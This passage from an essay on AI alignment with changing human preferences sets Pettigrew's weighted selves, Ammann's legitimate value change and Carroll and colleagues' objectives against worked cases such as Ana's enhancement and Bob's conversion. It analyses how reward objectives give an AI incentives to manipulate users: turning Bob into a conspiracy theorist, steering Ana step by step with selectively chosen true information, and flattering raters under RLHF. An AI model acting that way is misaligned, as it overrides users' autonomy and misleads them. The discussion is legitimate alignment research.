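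Suppose the AI applies this to Ana. If it declines to arrange the enhancement, she keeps her present preferences and no actual Ana objects. If it arranges the enhancement, she actually holds both sets of preferences, objecting at first and approving once enhanced. An AI that aimed only to avoid objections from actual selves would therefore decline. But the enhanced Ana rates her life at 12, higher than any rating on the other path, and someone might think this outweighs a few weeks of objection.

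The present Ana exists whatever happens, so her preferences are actual on both paths, and Briggs's proposal does not let the later Ana's preferences alone settle the choice. An AI following the proposal would have to weigh the present Ana's objection against the enhanced Ana's enthusiasm, which requires some way of adding up the ratings of different selves.

### Bob and the objectives that look ahead

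A designer could build the later self's judgement into an AI with either of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The final-reward objective scores every step by the reward function the person ends up with, including steps taken long before she acquired it. The real-time objective is more moderate because it scores each step by the reward function she has at that step, so her later preferences count only once she has them.

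Bob's case shows what each objective does. The ordinary Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100. But one exposure converts him, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving the ordinary Bob alone scores 0, the totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step are as follows.

| Steps the AI plans for | Real-time objective | Final-reward objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 |
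| 2 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | 1,000 |

With the real-time objective, an AI that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone. At two steps, the later gain exactly cancels the first loss. At three or more, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though he doesn't want this at the start. With the final-reward objective, the AI gains from converting Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. By the end of that step he is a believer and approves of the exposure that converted him, so it scores +100. Carroll and colleagues say that this objective gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because the total leaves out the original self's objections.

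Carroll and colleagues liken the final-reward objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. People compare a model's finished answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer they prefer. But people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. The model can therefore get a good rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information, and researchers have already documented such flattery. Carroll and colleagues say the comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and they also list the same method as a rough counterpart of the myopic objective, which covers only one step ahead.

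They find a closer match for the real-time objective in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show someone. Developers who train these systems by reinforcement learning generally use clicks as the reward. Each click reflects what the user likes at that moment, and earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference.

### Theorem 1

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, Theorem 1, about the real-time objective. It covers situations in which a person has two possible reward functions and the result of every action is certain. She moves from the first reward function to the second only if the AI takes a particular influencing action, and she can never move back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence her if the average score per step it could earn in the long run after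 doing so is higher than the best average it could earn otherwise.

The theorem holds because the loss from making the change is limited and occurs once, while the gain continues. It applies to Ana, because her procedure is certain to work and irreversible, but not strictly to Bob, who goes back to his ordinary outlook whenever the AI leaves him alone. Suppose Ana's ratings are yearly scores. If the AI arranges the enhancement, the present Ana scores the first year at 2 and the enhanced Ana scores every later year at 12. If it declines, she scores every year at 10. After five years both totals are 50. After six, arranging it leads by 62 to 60, and the lead grows by 2 every year.

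If Ana now hated the idea and rated it −1,000, the AI would have to plan several centuries ahead before accepting came out better. In the model, though, any finite objection only delays that point.

The theorem does not show that the influence would be bad, since a tutor who gives a bored pupil a lasting love of mathematics also accepts a small loss now for a steady gain later. But a designer should worry that the calculation works the same way for the pupil and for a person whom the AI has made easy to please.

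Limiting how far ahead the AI plans could prevent cases like Ana's, where an AI that planned for four years would decline on her behalf, but Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait scores high today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans for longer can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

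### Limiting which later preferences count

Someone who favours the later self could say that Bob is an unfair example. The argument was that the later self knows more, but Bob knows less since becoming a conspiracy theorist. On this view, an AI should follow later preferences only if the person acquired them by learning something. That gives the right answer for Bob, and for Jonathan, who learned something true about phones and driving from the warnings.

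This view is less helpful when an experience both teaches a person something and shapes what they want. Sebo and Paul describe someone committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, who is considering a career in finance in order to give the money away. After some years in the job, this person might decide that doing the most good requires spending more on themselves. They might have learned what the work demands, or they might be rationalising habits picked up from colleagues. An AI would have to know which it was before deciding whether the new preference counted, and the view provides no way to find out.

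Another reply is to count later approval only if the AI did not cause it. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective does roughly this. It uses an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences and life would have gone had the AI done nothing. Suppose Alice would have tired of healthy food anyway. The AI may then help her order what she now likes, which the initial-reward objective would forbid. But it gets no credit for contentment that it created by soothing her.

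One drawback is that the AI gets no credit for helping people see things better than they would have without it, which is much of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The objective does not prevent all harmful influence either. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the AI had done nothing, so the AI still has a reason to push him into a life he will dislike. Carroll and colleagues also accept that it can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing in practice. If someone has consulted an assistant every day for years, it is not obvious whether the baseline is a life in which the assistant goes silent today or one in which she never had it.

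In Ana's case, this reply reverses the answer the view first seemed to give. If the AI arranges the enhancement, it causes her later approval, so that approval does not count. Without the AI she would keep her present preferences, and based on those she should decline, just as she would if the AI followed her present wishes. But if a persuasive clinic would have talked her into the procedure had the AI done nothing, then the enhanced Ana's preferences belong to the baseline, and the AI should help her accept.

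## The view that present and future selves should be weighed together

An AI could weigh both Ana's present wishes and her later ones, so that it neither ignores the future self who will live with the result nor overrides her present objections. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops this idea in detail in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018; published as a book by Oxford University Press in 2019). He writes that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with their friends. He knew that the same might happen to him, and he did not know which set of values to decide by.

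### The person as a group

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. In *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, a piece for the London School of Economics, he says that he is not the same self he was at 17. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group, much as the chair of a committee might.

To decide in this way, a person lists the ways things could turn out, and for each one she includes the values she would hold at each time as well as the events. She then takes a weighted average of the ratings that her selves in that outcome would give it. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally, she applies the standard expected-value rule to these averages:

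Value of an act = sum, over the possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the act × weighted average of her selves' ratings of it)

Only the ratings of selves who exist in an outcome count in evaluating it, so the enhanced Ana's rating of 1 for declining is excluded, as it is under Briggs's proposal.

The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self uses her best estimate. But they do not all want the same things, so a later self could complain if the present self used only her own ratings.

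Pettigrew also argues for combining the ratings with a weighted average, because he thinks a compromise should be no further than necessary from the selves it is meant to represent. Ana's present self rates declining 10 and accepting 2, and her enhanced self would rate them 1 and 12. Rating both options 3 would be a poor compromise because the simple average, 5.5 for declining and 7 for accepting, is closer to both selves. Pettigrew proves that any compromise that is not a weighted average has an alternative closer to every self, and that no weighted average has one. The proof uses ordinary straight-line distance, which he defends separately. It does not determine which weighted average to choose.

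### Ana's threshold

Let w be the weight on Ana's present self, so that 1 − w is the weight on her later self. If Ana declines, her values stay the same and both selves rate the outcome 10, so declining is worth 10 whatever w is. Accepting is worth 2w + 12(1 − w), or 12 − 10w. This is more than 10 only if w is below 0.2, so Ana should accept only if her later self has more than four times the weight of her present self.

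Uncertainty about the later self changes the threshold. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the enhanced Ana rates accepting 12 and a 10 per cent chance that she regrets it and rates it 2, her expected rating is 11. Accepting is then worth 2w + 11(1 − w), so Ana should accept only if w is below 1/9, or about 0.11. The AI does not need to know what Ana will want if it can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

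Pettigrew's own example has the same structure. Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She currently rates the police job 3 and the conservation job 5, partly because a police officer has little room to direct her own work. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs, and as a police officer she would rate that life 10. If her past selves are left out, she should join the police when her present self's weight is below 5/7. This threshold is much higher than Ana's because the gain in Aneri's later rating is large compared with her present preference for conservation.

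### Reasons for weighting some selves more than others

Pettigrew does not think rationality requires any particular weights, but he offers considerations a person might reflect on when setting them. They rest on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected.

Pettigrew thinks that people sometimes have an obligation to give weight to what their past selves wanted, because those selves made sacrifices that benefit them now. His example is Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. Then, on the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to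 decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that Blandine has the university place only because of work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for the young woman to give that hope some weight.

If Ana's past selves would also have objected to the enhancement, their weight should be added to her present self's, and she should accept only if the total is less than 0.2.

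A second kind of connection comes from shared memories, beliefs and experiences. These usually fade with time, so a person may give less weight to a self fifty years away than to one a year away. A third comes from shared values, so Pettigrew gives less weight to a future self whose ratings of the relevant outcomes are further from the present ones. In his example, Fernando can make a binding decision to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If the later Fernando's weight were fixed, a strong enough wish to keep the money would always outweigh the present Fernando's generosity, which Pettigrew thinks is wrong. If the weight falls as the later Fernando's values become more extreme, the present Fernando can still bind himself.

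Pettigrew discusses two reasons against requiring equal weights, although they would be simpler. First, a person who had to give a self she barely recognises the same weight as her present self might feel alienated from her own decisions. Second, equal weights make it too easy to solve a problem by giving up the values that make it a problem. For example, someone living under oppression could work to reduce it or train herself not to mind it. If training herself would leave her later selves more content, equal weights could favour it, and most of us would think less of that choice.

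### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation for Ana assumed that her later self's 12 and her present self's 10 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining numbers from different scales to finding the Earth's average temperature by mixing Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other.

A standard way to measure one person's ratings is to see what risks she would take. Choose any two numbers for the worst and best outcomes. If she would be equally happy with a year abroad for certain and with a gamble that has a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the year abroad goes 60 per cent of the way up the scale. Because the two end numbers are arbitrary, we can double all her ratings, or add 5 to each, and they will still describe the same preferences. Doing this to the enhanced Ana's ratings changes nothing about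 what she would choose, but it changes what the present Ana should do:

| What we do to the enhanced Ana's ratings | Her rating of accepting | Ana should accept if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 12 | 0.2 |
| Double them | 24 | 7/11, or about 0.64 |
| Add 5 to each | 17 | 7/15, or about 0.47 |
| Halve them | 6 | No value of w is low enough |

If w is 0.5, Ana should decline on the original scale and accept on the doubled one.

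The "add 5" row shows a problem that arises only when selves change. When a fixed group of people votes on two options, adding 5 to one member's ratings raises both totals equally, so the result stays the same. But the enhanced Ana exists only if Ana accepts, so the extra 5 raises only the total for accepting. Pettigrew concludes that we have to fix the zero of each self's scale as well as the size of its units.

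One proposal sets every self's rating of her worst outcome at 0 and of her best at 1. If accepting and declining were the only outcomes, Ana's present self and the future self she would have after declining would both rate declining 1. Accepting would be worth 1 − w, where w is her present self's weight, so she should decline unless w is 0. Pettigrew rejects the rule because it would let a person improve her life by imagining something terrible. If Michael thinks of an outcome worse than any he had considered before, that outcome becomes his new 0, and his rating of a lemon ice cream goes up.

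Another proposal compares the present and future selves by using things that a person values equally before and after the change. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much as she ever did. But we are rating whole outcomes, such as eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer. Aneri comes to value every outcome of that kind more, so no whole outcome keeps the same value.

Pettigrew's own answer, the "matching intervals" solution, relies on comparing differences between ratings. Suppose Ana currently rates life in a tedious job at 0 and a life of travel at 9. She judges that her rating of accepting, now 2, would rise by as much as the present gap between the tedious job and declining, which is 10. The enhanced Ana would therefore rate accepting at 12. She also judges that her rating of declining, now 10, would fall by as much as the gap between the tedious job and the life of travel, so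 the enhanced Ana would rate declining at 1. These two judgements fix both the zero and the unit of the enhanced Ana's scale, so her ratings can't be doubled arbitrarily. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgements because they don't have to perceive how strong their desires are in absolute terms.

But a small error in these judgements matters. If Ana thinks her rating of accepting would rise by 12 instead of 10, the threshold for w moves from 0.2 to 1/3. If she thinks it would rise by only 8, the later rating is 10 and she should not accept unless w is 0. It is also unclear who can make the judgements. The enhanced Ana could compare her new desires with her memory of the old ones, although her new values might distort that memory. The present Ana has to decide, but she can only guess how the two sets of desires would compare.

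A deeper problem is that saying accepting would rise by 10 already involves comparing how much two selves value the same thing. Someone who doubts that such comparisons make sense will doubt this one too. Ana can use matching intervals to turn her comparisons into numbers, but this does not show that there is any fact that makes them right or wrong. The method seems most useful for ordinary changes of taste, where a person remembers both sets of wishes clearly, and least useful for transformative choices, where it is needed most.

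### Paul's objections

Paul had raised related worries before the book appeared, and Pettigrew discusses them in it. One is whether people can make these comparisons at all. The economist John Harsanyi had suggested comparing two people's ratings by imagining being each of them in turn and asking which one you would rather be. Pettigrew considers letting a person do this with her own future selves. Paul holds that people cannot imagine a transformed self well enough, and Pettigrew agrees it isn't obvious that he could judge whether it would be worse to lose his own job now or to be a parent whose child loses theirs. This is one reason he turns to matching intervals. But Ana would still have to estimate how much the enhancement would change her ratings, and it is hard to see how she could do that without imagining her enhanced self or relying on someone else's report.

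Paul also objects to relying on such reports. If Ana estimates her later ratings from statistics about people who have had the procedure, she treats her future self as a third party. Paul thinks she is then deferring to other people's values, which makes the decision inauthentic and leaves her alienated from it. Pettigrew replies that the rule is less restrictive than this suggests. The evidence usually allows a range of reasonable probabilities, and a person may use any of them, so she often has more than one permissible choice.

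That gives Ana some freedom, but it does not change where her information comes from, so Paul's complaint still seems to apply. It is less clear how much the complaint matters. People who ask a friend what parenthood is like also rely on someone else's experience, and few would call their decisions inauthentic. Pettigrew's weights also let Ana count her present values heavily, which makes the decision more her own than one based on the statistics alone.

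### Bykvist's alternative

The philosopher Krister Bykvist considered these choices earlier, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). Pettigrew chose his own title as a tribute to this paper, which he says comes closest to what he is trying to do. Bykvist imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. She will regret either choice, so asking what she would prefer afterwards gives no answer. His solution is to compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and to ignore how she would feel about the life she does not lead. If she would be mildly dissatisfied as a wife and miserable as a single woman, she should marry.

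For Ana, this appears to mean comparing the enhanced Ana's rating of the enhanced life, 12, with the unenhanced Ana's rating of the ordinary life, 10. On that comparison she should accept, as she should under Pettigrew's method if w were 0. Bykvist's account has the advantage that nobody has to choose weights for selves who disagree about the same life. But a person who cares strongly about her present values may think it recommends giving them up too easily. It also depends on comparing ratings across selves, since halving the enhanced Ana's ratings would turn her 12 into a 6 and reverse the answer.

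### What an AI would need to use the method

An AI that used Pettigrew's method for Ana would need to estimate what she might come to want and describe each outcome in enough detail. Pettigrew shows why the detail matters with a case in which he considers adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. He rates being her parent 2 and not adopting 1. Over the next ten years, as he forms a view of her temperament, he will come to prize whichever temperament he thinks she has and dislike the other. His overall rating of being Sophie's parent stays at 2 throughout, so a calculation with just two outcomes, adopting and not adopting, favours adoption. But if he lists each combination of her real temperament and his changing opinion of it separately, some outcomes contain years in which he prizes the wrong temperament, and he scores those years at −10. With equal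 weights on his selves, the value of adopting falls to 0, so he should not adopt.

Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in such detail that no past, present or possible future self would care about any further detail. A person would find this standard hard to meet. An AI might keep track of more details than Ana could, but it would still have to know what every self she might become would care about.

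Somebody also has to set w. If Ana sets it, she can get the answer she already favours by choosing a number above or below 0.2, and the AI will mostly be following her present wishes. This may still help her, because she would see how little weight she had to give her later self in order to decline. If the AI or its developers set w, their choice of 0.19 rather than 0.21 may decide the matter for her, and Pettigrew's considerations are not precise enough to justify either number. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew remarks that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy, a question an AI would raise directly by setting w.

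### Whether an AI could exploit the sum

An AI that can influence what Ana becomes may be able to raise the total by making her later self easier to please. If w is fixed at 0.9, accepting a change that Ana now rates 2 is worth 1.8 + 0.1 × R, where R is the later self's rating. This beats declining once R is above 82. Even a heavy weight on the present self doesn't protect her if the AI can make the later self enthusiastic enough. The real-time objective allows the same thing over a long enough period, because it in effect weights every step equally.

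Pettigrew's suggestion to give more extreme selves less weight would help only if the weight falls fast enough. For the AI to leave Ana alone, the later self's weight must stay below 8/(R − 2), which is 0.8 when R is 12, 0.1 when R is 82, and 0.01 when R is 802. If the weight fell more slowly, the AI would still be rewarded for producing an extreme enthusiast.

An AI could also change Ana gradually. Suppose it offers her ten small changes, one after another. At the first step, she rates her current life 10 and the next one 9, but the self she would become rates that next life 12. Because the two selves are so similar, each has a weight of 0.5, so the change is worth 10.5 and she accepts. The same reasoning applies at every later step, with each new self starting from a rating 2 points higher than the last. After ten steps, her final self rates her life 30, while the original Ana would have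 rated it 0. If the AI had offered the whole change at once, the final self might have had a weight of only 0.05, and the change would have been worth 1.5, against 10 for declining. An AI that recalculates the weights at each step can therefore lead her to a life she would have refused at the start.

A person whose weights move with their present self can also be exploited. Pettigrew imagines a friend offering him a free ticket to *In the Heights* or, for a small fee, one to *Hamilton*. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* and pays for it. By the afternoon his preference has reversed, and he pays again to switch, ending up with a ticket he could have had for nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued that it is irrational to care less about more distant selves in a way that exposes a person to this kind of loss. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because people have no reason to expect that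 anyone will offer them such a pair of choices. That reply is fair in ordinary life, but it is weaker when an AI knows how Ana's weights will shift and controls what she is offered and when.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry about nudges that change people's values. Pettigrew's weighted sum reduces the influence of the approval that such a nudge produces, because the earlier self's values also count. But if two later selves have the same ratings and the same connections to the present self, the sum treats them the same, even if the AI deliberately made one easy to please and the other's values changed through her own experience.

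## The view that it matters how the preferences change

Many people would trust a later Ana whose values had changed through her own experience, but not one whom an AI had made easy to please. They think the weight her preferences deserve depends on whether she had good reason to change as she did, not on whether she holds them now or will hold them later.

Defenders of this view disagree about how to test whether a change in preferences is acceptable. Some ask what the person would want if she knew more and had reflected fully. Others examine how the change came about, or compare the change with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

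### What a better-informed Ana would want

Many philosophers connect a person's good with her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if better informed and after full reflection. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, uses two examples to explain why. A thirsty person stops wanting to drink from a glass on learning that it holds poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In Norlin's (1995) summary of the idea, we find out what is good for Ana by asking, more or less, what she would choose for her own life once she had grasped, with her imagination as well as her intellect, where she stands and how each path would go. Her fully informed self acts as her "Ideal Advisor".

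Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a similar target for advanced AI. He distinguishes what a person decides from what she is really after, which he calls her volition. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, although the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B. In the full proposal, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what all of humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. It would then look for the wishes on which the predictions converge. Only the part about a single person applies to Ana's AI.

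Fred is an easy case because he wants the diamond throughout and is wrong only about where it is. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think an AI can follow better-informed preferences in cases like his, where people change their minds because they learn something or think harder. But they point out that preferences also drift, or change when people deliberately adopt a new way of life or go through something that transforms them. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, so an AI cannot use better information to choose between them.

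Ana's choice contains both kinds of change. The enhancement will sharpen her thinking, so asking what she would want if she thought much faster is more or less asking the enhanced Ana, who says 12. If the AI instead asks what she would want with more facts but her present mind, she may still say 2. So whoever defines the ideal Ana also decides the answer.

### Can one adviser know both lives?

The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised objections to the ideal adviser. Rosati's paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. She asks how anyone can compare these paths when each would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates.

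Sobel's reason for doubt is that a person can be vividly aware of the facts of a case and still be "dead to the import" of them (quoted in Daniel Villiger's 2024 review of work on transformative experience). Some experiences reveal that import. An adviser comparing two lives would therefore need those experiences as well as the facts, and having them would change her.

Suppose an ideal Ana tries to learn what both of her possible lives are like by living them. If she lives the ordinary life first, she will look back on it with the enhanced Ana's values. If she lives the enhanced life first, the ordinary life may feel like a loss, which it wouldn't to an Ana who had known nothing else. She could forget each life before starting the next and then recover both sets of memories at once. But the Ana who compares the memories must have some temperament, and the result may depend on whether she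 values sharpness or contentment more.

We could try to remove such quirks from the adviser until she is impartial. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel objects that a full-information account removes limitations that help make us able to value things as we do. An adviser without them may care about little that matters to Ana. Murphy also reports Rosati's objection that the wishes of such a hypothetical self would lack authority over the real one. Norlin reports a related premise of Rosati's, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

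Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the adviser account against one of Rosati's arguments. Rosati holds that the account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. If Ana admires people who think clearly, her adviser should consider that. This seems right, but it helps less if the procedure would also change Ana's ideals.

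The objections do not apply to modest uses of the method. An AI can tell Ana that she has misread the success rate, and it does not need a perfect adviser to know that she would want to hear it.

### Building an ideal self into an objective

Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as a rough example of their privileged-reward objective, in which the designer picks one reward function as correct. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but say such a function is hard to pick in complex settings. For Ana's AI, someone would have to choose between the adviser with her present mind and the adviser who thinks faster.

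Even a well-chosen reward function does not ensure that the person will come to share the preferences it rewards. If a designer prioritizes Derek's ambition to be a poet, the AI still pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. This moves him away from that ambition without lowering the AI's score.

Ana might also be unable to become her ideal self. The model of changing preferences includes only cognitive states that a person can reach. Carroll and colleagues note that the states we aspire to may be unreachable, and that including them would require further judgements about whose preferences count. If an AI served an ideal self that Ana could never become, she might never approve of the result.

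### Ammann's account of legitimate change

While the objections to an ideal adviser all concern where a person ends up, the researcher Nora Ammann looks at how the person gets there. In *Premise one* (2023) and the posts that follow it, she argues that values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures by which an institution gains and uses power. Similarly, a value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever we think of the new values.

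Ammann compares people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something he is missing, so he spends weeks listening closely and comes to love jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Nearly everyone would think that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. Both end up loving the same music, so the music can't explain the difference.

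She suggests that the difference is how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. The cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa, even if she chose freely to attend its first meetings.

Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the company had commercial reasons for its recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann thinks the case has some features of a legitimate change and some of an illegitimate one. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

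### Callard on working towards a value

Ammann's description of Daniel draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire values they do not yet have. Daniel cannot give the reasons a jazz lover would give, because he has only an inkling of what is good about jazz. His reasons are what Callard calls proleptic, meaning that they rest on anticipating a value he cannot yet fully grasp.

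This partly answers Paul's worry about choosing a life whose value one cannot know. The person in Paul's vampire story has to decide all at once, without being able to learn beforehand what vampires value. Daniel learns a little more about jazz at each concert and can use what he learns to decide whether to go to the next. Callard argues that people can acquire values rationally in this way, even though they could not have justified those values at the start.

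The answer is partial because some transformative choices contain a step that nobody can take gradually. Someone who hopes to become a good parent can spend time with a friend's children, but having a child of her own is a single step.

### Two routes to the same Ana

Suppose Ana accepts the enhancement after a year of thought. In one version of that year, she suspects she would value a clearer mind but can't quite say why. She takes up mathematics, talks to people who are glad of the procedure and people who regret it, and tries a drug that has a similar effect for a few hours. She puts the decision off twice. Her AI answers her questions and finds people for her to talk to.

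In the other version, Ana has no interest in the procedure. Her AI predicts that she would rate it 12 afterwards, so it sets out to make her want it. It mentions the procedure when she is frustrated at work and recommends interviews only with satisfied patients. Everything it tells her is true. After a year she asks for the procedure, believing the idea was her own.

The enhanced Ana is the same at the end of both years and approves equally, so an AI with the final-reward objective would score the two outcomes the same. On Ammann's account they differ, because Ana set the direction of the change in one and the AI set it in the other.

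The second Ana could have refused at any point, but she did not know there was anything to resist, so the freedom to stop does not seem to be enough. A useful further test is whether the AI would still have influenced her if she had known what it was doing. If it had said at the start that it meant to change her mind and would show her only the satisfied patients, she would probably have asked to see the rest. The first Ana's AI passes this test because she already knew everything it was doing.

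Gradual change doesn't guarantee that the change is acceptable either. An AI can lead someone by small, agreeable steps to a life she would have refused at the start. If the AI chose each step to make the next one attractive, her case looks like Daniel's, but the way her preferences changed is more like Finley's.

Both versions end with an irreversible procedure, and Ammann's criteria seem too strict for such cases. Ana cannot change course once she has accepted. The same is true of having a child, yet few people would call a well-considered decision to become a parent illegitimate. A commenter on Ammann's posts compares such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. We might reply that the ability to stop matters most before the irreversible step. Becoming a parent could then count as legitimate, but the legitimacy of any such change would depend almost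 entirely on what happens before that step.

### Obstructing a change

In the abstract of a workshop talk, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. One of her arguments for the second demand comes from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and concluded that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

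She thinks an AI could prevent legitimate change without anyone intending it, through a process that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. What we value directs our attention, and when we turn a value into a number, we attend to what the number covers and neglect the rest. Students who care about their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious, which makes them less likely to see what the grades leave out.

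An AI that works from an explicit record of someone's values could have a similar effect. Ammann gives the example of George, who asks his assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant matches its suggestions to his recorded values, he will hear about things he already likes and may never come across a hobby that would have surprised him. The AI could narrow his life in this way even if it took great care never to influence him.

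### What the inaction baseline forbids

Comparing a person with how she would have been without the AI may avoid the need to judge which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way. A person's natural reward evolution is the set of paths her reward function might take if the AI did nothing, with the probability of each. An AI influences her if it changes those probabilities.

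Their natural-shifts objective uses these probabilities as weights. At each step, it scores the AI's action by every reward function the person might have had without the AI, in proportion to how likely she was to have it. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, there would be a chance p that Ana had the procedure elsewhere. Using the ratings from her table, the two options score:

Arranging the procedure = 2(1 − p) + 12p = 2 + 10p

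Declining = 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

Arranging it scores higher once p is above 8/19, or about 0.42. If p is 0.5, arranging it scores 7 and not arranging it scores 5.5, so the AI arranges it. Ana had an even chance of keeping her present preferences, and the AI has reduced that chance to zero. The objective's standard of judgement comes from the life Ana would have without the AI, but the objective does not stop the AI from changing that life.

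Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows the same weakness. A user who never saw clickbait would keep trusting the recommendations, and a trusting user likes each piece of clickbait when it appears. The natural-shifts objective scores every recommendation by that trusting user's reward function, so the real user's disillusionment after seeing the clickbait does not count.

The constrained real-time objective closes this gap. It scores the AI as the real-time objective does, but the AI may use only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's natural reward evolution unchanged. If Ana had an even chance of having the procedure, she must still have one, so the AI can neither arrange it for her nor talk her out of it.

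A cognitive state in the model includes beliefs and emotions, so an AI could break this constraint by telling Ana a relevant fact. If the clinic that might persuade her is lying, an AI that exposed the lie could also break the constraint, because it would change the course her preferences would otherwise have taken. Carroll and colleagues found that in most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

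"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" recommends more caution about influence where it is especially hard to say what it would mean for the AI to do nothing. The paper's ParetoUD objective lets the AI act only where every possible self would be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing. This can leave the AI with nothing useful to do, in which case the paper suggests that designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

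### Norms for the role an AI plays

A good maths tutor changes some of what pupils want, but a bank's chatbot shouldn't change what its customers value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. They argue that developers already train AI systems on norms to some extent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators mostly judge answers by the standards of helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than by what they want for themselves.

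Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume that it knows what a person values, or apply her preferences from one part of life to another without good reason. It accepts that some options may not be comparable, and helps her make a better-informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It recognises that her values can outweigh her immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It takes other people into account, and may refuse to help her harm them.

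Compared with the objectives that Carroll and colleagues tested, this approach has the advantage that Ana's AI can act without first working out which Ana is right. It rules out the year of steering and allows the year of answering questions. The difficulty is now in deciding what the norms allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal assistant allows "normatively acceptable" ways of changing, and they refer to Ammann's work for this, so the cases that are unclear for her are unclear for them too. They say that society will have to decide collectively what the ideal requires.

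Roles may also conflict. An assistant that tutors Ana on Monday and gives her medical advice on Tuesday would be allowed to shape her tastes on the first day but not the second, and she might not notice which role it was in.

### Kanwal and Tran's five limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, try to combine several of these ideas into one set of constraints. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and want designers to govern it. In their model, a person has preferences at four levels: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The AI looks for policies that it estimates will improve her well-being over time, but may use only those that stay within five limits.

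| Limit | What the AI must do | How it would apply to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between her levels of preference below a set amount | It may not feed a craving for quick success that undermines her commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep her dissatisfaction, as judged from her final preferences, below a set amount | She is content whether she accepts or declines, so both pass |
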